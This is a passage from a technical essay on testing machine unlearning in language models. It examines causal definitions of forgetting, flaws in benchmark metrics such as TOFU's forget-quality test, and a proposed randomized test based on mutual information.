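Dependence between outputs and the forget set does not prove that the model retains knowledge from that set, either. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) give the example of a newspaper report that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday, and a Wikipedia article that mentions a strong tremor in the Japanese capital at the start of the week. If the newspaper withdraws its report, a retrained model should still know about the earthquake from the Wikipedia article, but it should lose the newspaper's wording and, unless another source gives it, the exact magnitude.

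To test this, they built a benchmark of 120 invented professors described in five documents. Sixty professors appear in all five, in a different style each time, and each document also describes 12 professors who appear in no other. After one document is removed, the model should forget its phrasing and its 12 unique professors but keep the 60 shared ones. Most of the nine methods tested could remove the phrasing, but they often failed to remove knowledge of the unique professors without damaging the shared facts.

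The four-city example has the same overlap if the retain set contains an interview that also reports the author's true birthplace, B. B is then a common cause of F and R, so the graph has B → F and B → R instead of the two-way arrows between F and R in CaMU's graph. The retrained model learns only from R, so the other arrows are R → Y and Q → Y.

No arrow leads from F to Y, but the path F ← B → R → Y is open. Conditioning on the question does not block it. Summing over what the retain set might say gives

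P(y | q, f) = Σ_r P(y | q, r) P(r | f)

The forgotten document f appears in the last factor because it is evidence about what the interview says. Suppose the document is always right, while the interview names the true city with probability 0.7 and each other city with probability 0.1. The retrained model answers with the city named in the interview with probability 0.85 and with each other city with probability 0.05. If the document says Lisbon, the model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.61. If the document says Oslo, the model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.13.

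The retrained model therefore violates Y ⊥ F | Q. To satisfy the condition, a developer would have to stop the model from using knowledge from the interview that it is supposed to keep. CiPO could have this side effect because it trains the model on a false answer even when the retain set supports the true one.

Conditioning on the retain set R as well as Q blocks the path at R. Given that the interview names Lisbon, the model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.85 regardless of the document's contents, so Y ⊥ F | Q, R holds.

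Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) give another reason to include R in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, where they show that different datasets can produce the same trained model but require different results once the same examples are removed. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest number in its data produces the model "3" from both {3, 5, 9} and {3, 8, 9}. If somebody asks to delete 3, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, and nobody can tell which is right from the model and the request alone. The correct output after unlearning depends on the retain set, so a definition that leaves R out cannot identify it.

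However, if the interview in R were always right too, conditioning on R would leave only one possibility for the document. With no variation left in F, any model would satisfy the condition, including the original one before unlearning. This is the same problem as having a single forget set, and the solution is again to set the document by hand. For example, we can change the document's answer to Oslo and leave the interview's as Lisbon. A model trained on both texts will probably give Lisbon a lower probability after the change, so it fails. The retrained model's output stays the same, so it passes. Intervening on F is therefore safer than conditioning on R when the two sets contain the same facts.

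Other work makes similar distinctions without using causal graphs. *LoTUS* (2025) separates information specific to the forget set from "global" information that the retained data also support, and requires removing only the specific information. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) divides the retain set into examples closely related to the forget set and the rest, because unlearning is most likely to harm performance on the related examples. *BLUR* (2025) finds that methods that look effective on standard benchmarks fail when a single prompt combines forgotten and retained questions, or when the forget and retain sets depend on each other.

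### Why lower accuracy can mean worse unlearning

Shared information can lead an unlearning method in the wrong direction. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, start with a forget set chosen at random from the training data. To a retrained model, these examples are just like new test examples, so it should do about equally well on both. For any margin ε,

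P(|accuracy on test data − accuracy on F| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

With 1,000 forgotten examples, the probability of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 2 exp(−5), or 1.3%. With 100 examples, the formula gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative. So for a large random forget set, a method that lowers accuracy on F far below test accuracy is moving the model away from the retrained one.

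Their next result concerns methods that lower the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. In the simplest case, a classifier has one weight, w, and every example supports the same positive value of it. Using an exponential loss and a penalty λ on large weights, the original and retrained models both minimise

e^(−w) + (λ/2)w²

Removing some of the examples doesn't change the trained model, because the remaining ones contain the same information. With λ = 0.1, the original model already matches the retrained one exactly, with w = 1.75 in both. The unlearning method subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set. The two cancel, leaving only the penalty, so w goes to zero and the classifier can no longer tell the classes apart.

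Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, in a range of less extreme cases, the original weight lies between the retrained weight and the one the method moves toward. Any step then moves the weight further from the retrained one, so stopping early doesn't help. In experiments on CIFAR-10, most settings either barely changed the model or badly damaged it. A few runs did better, but choosing them required comparing them with retrained models. The criticism does not apply to methods that avoid worsening performance on the forget set, such as Koloskova and colleagues' certified method.

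### Entanglement between facts and inside the model

Facts can also be connected within the forget set. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025, revised 2026), Shah, Hu and Le studied this with the Harry Potter books and with US senators from 2000 to 2010. They mapped which people, places and other entities appear together, then scored each question by adding 0.85^k for every mention of an entity, where k is the number of steps between that entity and a central figure. A question that names a central character and another two steps away scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72.

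Before unlearning, models recalled high-scoring facts more often, and the correlations between score and recall ranged from 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after the 2023 name-swapping method. They became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, after gradient ascent on the forget set combined with a penalty for changing other outputs. This pattern held for both subjects and all four models. Shah and colleagues suggest that name swapping hides answers but leaves the connections between facts in place, whereas gradient ascent damages parameters that many connected facts share.

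Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall. Shah and colleagues inferred their explanation from outputs, without inspecting the models' internals. To show that the score affects recall, they reworded questions to raise or lower it. Raising a low score increased recall from 11% to 69% after name swapping but reduced it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Lowering a high score had the opposite effects.

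This experiment intervenes on the question, Q. It shows that wording affects what an unlearned model reveals, perhaps partly because the new wording contains more clues. It does not show that a fact leaks because of how the training data connected it to other facts. Testing that would require changing the data and retraining. A definition conditional on Q has to hold for each wording separately, so the large changes in recall are a good reason to test many wordings.

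Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, intervened on the model instead. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text and chose biology as the subject to forget. In each block, they reserved a small group of parameters for biology. For part of the training, they updated only that group on biology articles and switched it off for a tenth of the other articles. The share of training steps that used this procedure ranged from 0% to 100% across the six models. A larger share made the model's internal representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects.

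Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to all six models and compared how much knowledge of other subjects was damaged at the same level of forgetting. In the models with the most distinct representations, the damage was about four times smaller with RMU and with a form of gradient ascent. It was only 1.3 times smaller with the third method, which pushes the parameters away from their original values, and the error ranges overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the difference. However, Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement.

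## How independence could be tested

A test of Y ⊥ F | Q has to show whether a model's outputs change when the forget set changes. Most published scores instead measure how far the outputs are from the true answer.

### Scores that reward distance from the truth

The answer-forgetting score in the CiPO experiments is a harmonic mean of three measures of difference from the original answer, so it is highest when the new answer has nothing in common with the old one. A model that had never been trained on the forget set would score lower. Li and colleagues measured their model's ROUGE score, which reflects word overlap with the original answers, before and after training it on the invented authors. On the forget-set questions, the score rose from 0.4036 to 0.7870. About half of the overlap was therefore present before this training, probably because an answer tends to repeat much of its question.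 *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the original benchmark of invented authors, reports similar figures for two other models, with increases from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi-1.5.

An overlap of 0.4036 enters the forgetting score as 0.5964. Even if the other two measures were perfect, the harmonic mean would be 3 / (1/0.5964 + 1 + 1) = 0.82. Gradient ascent scored 0.9683 with the 5% forget set and almost the same with the 10% set, which is possible only if its word overlap was below 0.1. It therefore scored higher on forgetting than a model that had never heard of the authors, even though its utility was zero. A retrained model would probably score lower than either, since it would learn the usual phrasing of the answers from the authors left in its training data.

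Li and colleagues also generate their test outputs with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one output per question, but independence concerns the whole distribution of outputs. Suppose that after unlearning, the Oslo model answers "Lisbon" with probability 0.50, "Oslo" with 0.40 and the other two cities with 0.05 each, and that the Quito and Turin models favour their own cities in the same way. Greedy decoding returns "Lisbon" from all three models, although a few sampled answers would reveal which document each model was trained on.

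In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested the scores used to evaluate unlearning. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter model on the forget-set facts, in formats such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 more on similar text without those facts. When one model is picked at random from each group, the one that knows the facts has the higher ROUGE score 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a score no better than chance. Many models that appeared from their ROUGE scores to have unlearned the facts relearned them faster than a retrained model learned them. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kinds of checks to scores for models that handle both images and text.

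### TOFU's comparison with a retrained model

TOFU also has a test that uses a retrained model as its reference. For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio:

R_truth = [ average over â of P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

Here ã is a paraphrase of the true answer, each â is one of five false answers in the same form, and |·| counts tokens. A model that knows the answer finds the paraphrase more likely than the falsehoods, so its ratio is low. The forget set yields one collection of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them. With G_U(x) and G_R(x) for the share of each model's ratios at or below x, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

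D = max_x |G_U(x) − G_R(x)|

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both collections came from the same distribution. For n questions, it is about 2 exp(−nD²). Maini and colleagues call the p-value "forget quality" and count higher values as better.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and with few questions the test can miss a large one. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test with 400 questions detects any gap above 0.10, but with 40 questions the gap has to exceed 0.30. The test also does not account for which question each ratio came from. If the unlearned model had ratios of 0.5 and 2 on two questions and the retrained model had 2 and 0.5, D would be zero, although the models differ on both questions.

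A low p-value is ambiguous too. Maini and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B, none of which had undergone unlearning, with retrained models:

| Model | p-value, 10% forget set | 5% forget set | 1% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0005 |
| Trained on none of the authors | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.165 |
| Random parameters | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0005 |

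The second and third models were never trained on the forget set, so their outputs cannot depend on it. Yet the model with random parameters fails as badly as the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues describe the model in the middle row as indistinguishable from the retrained ones, but two of its three p-values are below 0.05. It fails because it was not trained on the retained authors either. The test therefore checks whether a model agrees with a retrained model on one summary of the outputs, not whether its outputs are independent of the forget set. Maini and colleagues also warn that a model producing gibberish might pass, because it can assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, and they rely on the utility score to exclude it.

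*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the p-value rose sharply without any apparent forgetting. Gradient ascent on 1% of the authors raised the base-10 logarithm of the p-value from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still recited original answers word for word, for example that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The probabilities of the paraphrases had moved close to the retrained model's, while the original wording was still very likely. The model still clearly failed the test at −5.03, but anyone ranking methods by p-value would have seen a large improvement.

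Cho and colleagues' alternative, FADE, compares whole distributions. It samples 100 answers per question from each model and measures how much less likely the other model finds them:

FADE = E_{y∼retrained} [log P_ret(y | q) − log P_unl(y | q)] + E_{y∼unlearned} [log P_unl(y | q) − log P_ret(y | q)]

Two retrained models also differ slightly because of randomness in training, so the score between them serves as a baseline. None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came close to this baseline, and gradient ascent moved further away the longer it ran. The retrained models were not trained on any text about the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, but they made similar guesses about her father's profession, such as videographer or dermatologist. The unlearned models gave these guesses very low probability and produced repeated words, gibberish or a refusal instead.

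FADE is a good test of the retraining standard, but a model can fail it even when its outputs are independent of the forget set. In the four-city example, a model that gives each city a probability of 0.25 reveals nothing about the document, but its FADE score against the retrained model is 0.39 because the retrained model gives Lisbon the highest probability. FADE also needs a retrained model. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) proposes comparing the unlearned model with the original one instead, and correcting for the change that further training on retained data causes even on unfamiliar text.

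### Testing by intervention on an input

None of these tests changes the forget set. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025, revised 2026) tests unlearning by intervening on an input feature, such as a loan applicant's location, rather than on the forget set. In its example, a bank is no longer allowed to use location to predict defaults, so it removes location from the model. The model still receives the applicant's commuting distance, which depends on location. Changing only the location then has no effect on the prediction, but if the applicant moved house, their commuting distance would change and so would the prediction.

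CAFÉ needs only the model's predictions, some ordinary data, and a causal graph that states which inputs depend on the feature. It works as follows:

1. Take a real case x and set the feature Z to one value, θ₀, then to another, θ₁.
2. Each time, recompute every input that depends on Z, using relationships estimated from the data. Keep whatever was peculiar to this case, such as an unusually long commute for the area.
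3. Query the model M′ on both versions and record the difference.
4. Average the absolute differences over all test cases T:

I(M′) = (1/|T|) Σ_x |M′(x with Z = θ₁) − M′(x with Z = θ₀)|

Taking absolute values stops a rise for one person from cancelling a fall for another. In its strictest form, CAFÉ reports a failure when a lower confidence limit for I(M′) is above zero.

Mazhar and Galhotra tested CAFÉ on two standard simulated systems, one for car insurance and one for patient monitoring. For each system, they used four unlearning methods to produce 60 models that still depended on the feature, and added 15 models that did not. CAFÉ classified all 150 models correctly. Checks that changed only the feature caught 75% of the models that still depended on it, but none of those retrained without it. On census data, CAFÉ estimated that 94% of the influence of a person's sex on predicted income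 remained after such retraining, largely because another column recorded whether the person was a husband or a wife.

These results depend on the graph. When Mazhar and Galhotra added a false arrow from the feature to an input that a clean model used, CAFÉ wrongly flagged 93% of the clean models in one system and 80% in the other. A missing arrow could hide a real failure if it was the only route. In their tests, deleting the most influential arrow hid no failures because other routes remained.

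The method cannot be applied directly to a forget set. A feature is part of the question Q, so a tester can change it with a new query and observe how one fixed model responds. The condition Y ⊥ F | Q allows the output Y to depend on anything in the question. The forget set F was part of the model's training data, which no query can change. Mazhar and Galhotra note that an intervention on training records would change whether they are in the training set, and that adapting their paired comparisons to text remains an open problem.

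Two findings from *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) apply to language models. In one simulated case, a feature raised predictions by 0.53 through one route and lowered them by 0.50 through another. A test that tolerated slightly more than the net effect of 0.03 would have passed the model, even though it relied heavily on the feature. Mazhar and Galhotra also found that age had a moderate influence on income predictions overall but dominated them for people under 40, so a test of a language model should examine each question separately before averaging. They caution that passing every test does not prove that no influence remains.

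### Why the tester has to set the forget set

A tester could try to avoid retraining by collecting existing models, their training data and their users' questions, and checking the statistics for conditional independence. A theorem by Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, limits this approach. Suppose a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z must raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are. Then the test also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. Any data that seem to show dependence could also have come from a distribution in which X and Y each depend on Z in a very complicated way but are otherwise unconnected.

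A useful test therefore needs an assumption. The test Shah and Peters propose predicts X and Y separately from Z, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It is reliable only if both predictions are accurate enough.

The theorem does not apply if Z takes only a few values, because the tester can run an ordinary independence test at each value. This can work for questions to a language model, since the tester can ask exactly the same question thousands of times. Logs of real conversations are much closer to the hard case, because long prompts rarely repeat. If the retain set shares facts with the forget set, Z must include it too, which makes testing even harder because every company has a different retain set. The tester can avoid this problem by holding the retain set fixed.

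Shah and Peters mention a second exception, that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of X given Z is known. If the tester draws the city in the document at random, without regard to the question, the distribution of F given Q is known exactly. Randomising the document thus removes confounding and makes a valid test possible.

### Memorisation as an effect of training

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a tester can learn from a single training run. The researchers define memorisation of a text as the model's log-likelihood for that text minus what it would have been had the model not trained on it. Nobody can observe the second quantity for a text in the training data, so they estimate it from texts outside the training data.

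Their preferred estimator, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose a batch of texts has an average log-likelihood of −300 just before the model trains on it and −285 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, texts outside the training data improve from −295 to −290. The batch gained 15 and the other texts gained 5, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 10. The estimate is valid if both groups would have improved equally without that training and training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

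Lesci and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of models with public training data and checkpoints. Larger models memorised more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no measurable memorisation. After the first pass through the data, the most recent batches were memorised most strongly, while many earlier ones no longer had a detectable effect. A test of unlearning should therefore first confirm that the original model memorised the document. Otherwise, a method that does nothing will pass.

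They also criticise the common shortcut of counting a text as memorised whenever the model can complete it. This assumes that the model couldn't have completed the text without training on it, which is reasonable for a long, complex passage but not for a short, predictable one. The forgetting scores are based on a similar mistaken assumption, that a model that had never learned the material would produce zero overlap.

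The same calculation could check unlearning. If the batch in the example fell to −320 after unlearning while the other texts stood at −292, the batch would have lost 20 since the start and the others gained 3. The estimated effect would be −23, meaning that the model assigns the texts a lower probability than if it had never trained on them. This would improve a forgetting score, although the texts still influence the model. However, the estimate is a batch average, so opposite effects on different documents could produce a zero. It also measures only how well the model predicts the texts themselves, so it could miss a dependence that appears only in answers to questions. Unlearning may also make the model worse at similar texts it never trained on, which would bias the comparison.

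Lesci and colleagues distinguish how much one particular model memorises from the average over many training runs, which they regard as a property of the architecture. The definition of unlearning used here is of the second kind, because it concerns the whole process of training and unlearning. Repeating the process therefore tests the method, but the one model a company releases may leak more or less than average.

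### A direct test

In the four-city example, the tester can measure dependence on the forget set directly:

1. Write four versions of the document that differ only in the city, and keep the retain set fixed.
2. Train five models on each version, with different random seeds, and check that they learned the city.
3. Apply the unlearning method to all 20 models, giving it the version that each model trained on.
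4. Ask every model the same questions, and sample 100 outputs per question from each.
5. For each question, estimate the mutual information between the document and the output.

The third step matters because a method that uses the document can leak its contents through the changes it makes to the model. The table gives invented results for the question about the author's birthplace, with 500 answers for each version of the document.

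| City in the document | "Lisbon" | "Oslo" | "Quito" | "Turin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 150 | 115 | 120 | 115 |
| Oslo | 290 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Quito | 295 | 90 | 25 | 90 |
| Turin | 285 | 100 | 95 | 20 |

The models name the documented city in only 215 of the 2,000 answers, or 11%. They would get a better forgetting score than a retrained model, which would name it 25% of the time. But if the answers were independent of the document, all four rows would be the same apart from chance. Instead, each city appears least often in the row for its own document. Lisbon is still the most common answer in its own row because of the author's surname, but it appears there only about half as often as in the other rows.

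With N(f, y) for the number of times answer y followed document f, N(f) and N(y) for the row and column totals, and N = 2,000, the estimate is

Î = Σ_f Σ_y (N(f, y) / N) log₂ [ N · N(f, y) / (N(f) · N(y)) ]

This comes to 0.11 bits, compared with 1.42 bits before unlearning. The best possible guess about the document from one answer would be right 32% of the time instead of 25%. Repeating the question would allow a much better guess. "Oslo" appears in 4% of the Oslo models' answers and in 18% to 23% of the other models' answers, so 100 answers from one model would usually be enough to tell whether its document named Oslo.

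Random variation makes the estimate slightly positive even when the true value is zero. To allow for this, the tester can shuffle the document labels among the 20 models many times and recompute the estimate each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an estimate of at least 0.11 bits. All 100 answers from a model must keep the same label in each shuffle, because they share the peculiarities of its training run. One model per document is not enough, because shuffling four labels among four models only renames the rows and leaves the estimate unchanged. The tester could not then separate the document's influence from ordinary differences between runs. With two models per document, there are 105 ways to divide the eight models into pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

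A high p-value would have the same weakness here as in TOFU's test. To support a claim of independence, the tester should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 0.01 bits per answer, and check that an upper confidence limit for the leak is below it.

For reasoning models, the output in step 4 includes the trace, and almost every trace is unique, so counting does not work. The tester could instead train a classifier to guess the document from the trace and answer together, then test it on outputs from models not used in its training. Accuracy reliably above 25% would prove dependence, but 25% accuracy would show only that this classifier did not detect any.

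### What the test would cost and miss

Training a large language model from scratch 20 times is not feasible. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar proposal from a 2023 unlearning competition, which called for more than 500 copies of a model. Adding the documents during fine-tuning, as TOFU does, would take less compute because all 20 models would share the compute-intensive early training. Dorna and colleagues' 60 models show that this is practical at a small scale. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation in a 410-million-parameter model predicted memorisation in a 12-billion-parameter one. This gives some reason to start with small models, although unlearning may not scale in the same way.

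The tester can also get many experiments from one training run. Suppose 200 invented authors are each randomly assigned one of the four cities, and one model learns and then unlearns all 200 documents. For each author, the tester ranks the cities by the probability the model gives them. If the outputs are independent of the documents, the documented city will come first for about 50 authors, and for between 38 and 62 in roughly 95% of tests. A count of 120 would mean the model still has some knowledge of the documents, and a count of 5 would mean it avoids the documented cities. CiPO would get a count of zero if its training fully succeeded, because its replacement is never the true city. This version tests one particular model and needs no retrained reference, but the tester has to plant the random facts before training, so it can't assess a request to remove a real document that a model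 has already learned.

Both versions can miss dependence in several places:

- **Other questions.** The test covers only the questions asked. Different wordings, other languages, long conversations and prompts that suppress the reasoning trace could each reveal the city.
- **Rare outputs.** If an answer never appears in 500 independent samples, its probability could still be as high as 0.6%. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids this for short answers, but not for long traces.
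- **The existence of the document.** Models that always refuse would pass, because only the city varies. Comparing them with a fifth group, trained without the document and given no unlearning, would detect this.
- **Knowledge inside the model.** Suppressed knowledge can return after further training, so the tester would have to fine-tune all the models in the same way and repeat the questions.
- **Realistic documents.** Facts added at the end of training may be easier or harder to remove than facts that a model met once, years of data earlier, and has since connected with many others.
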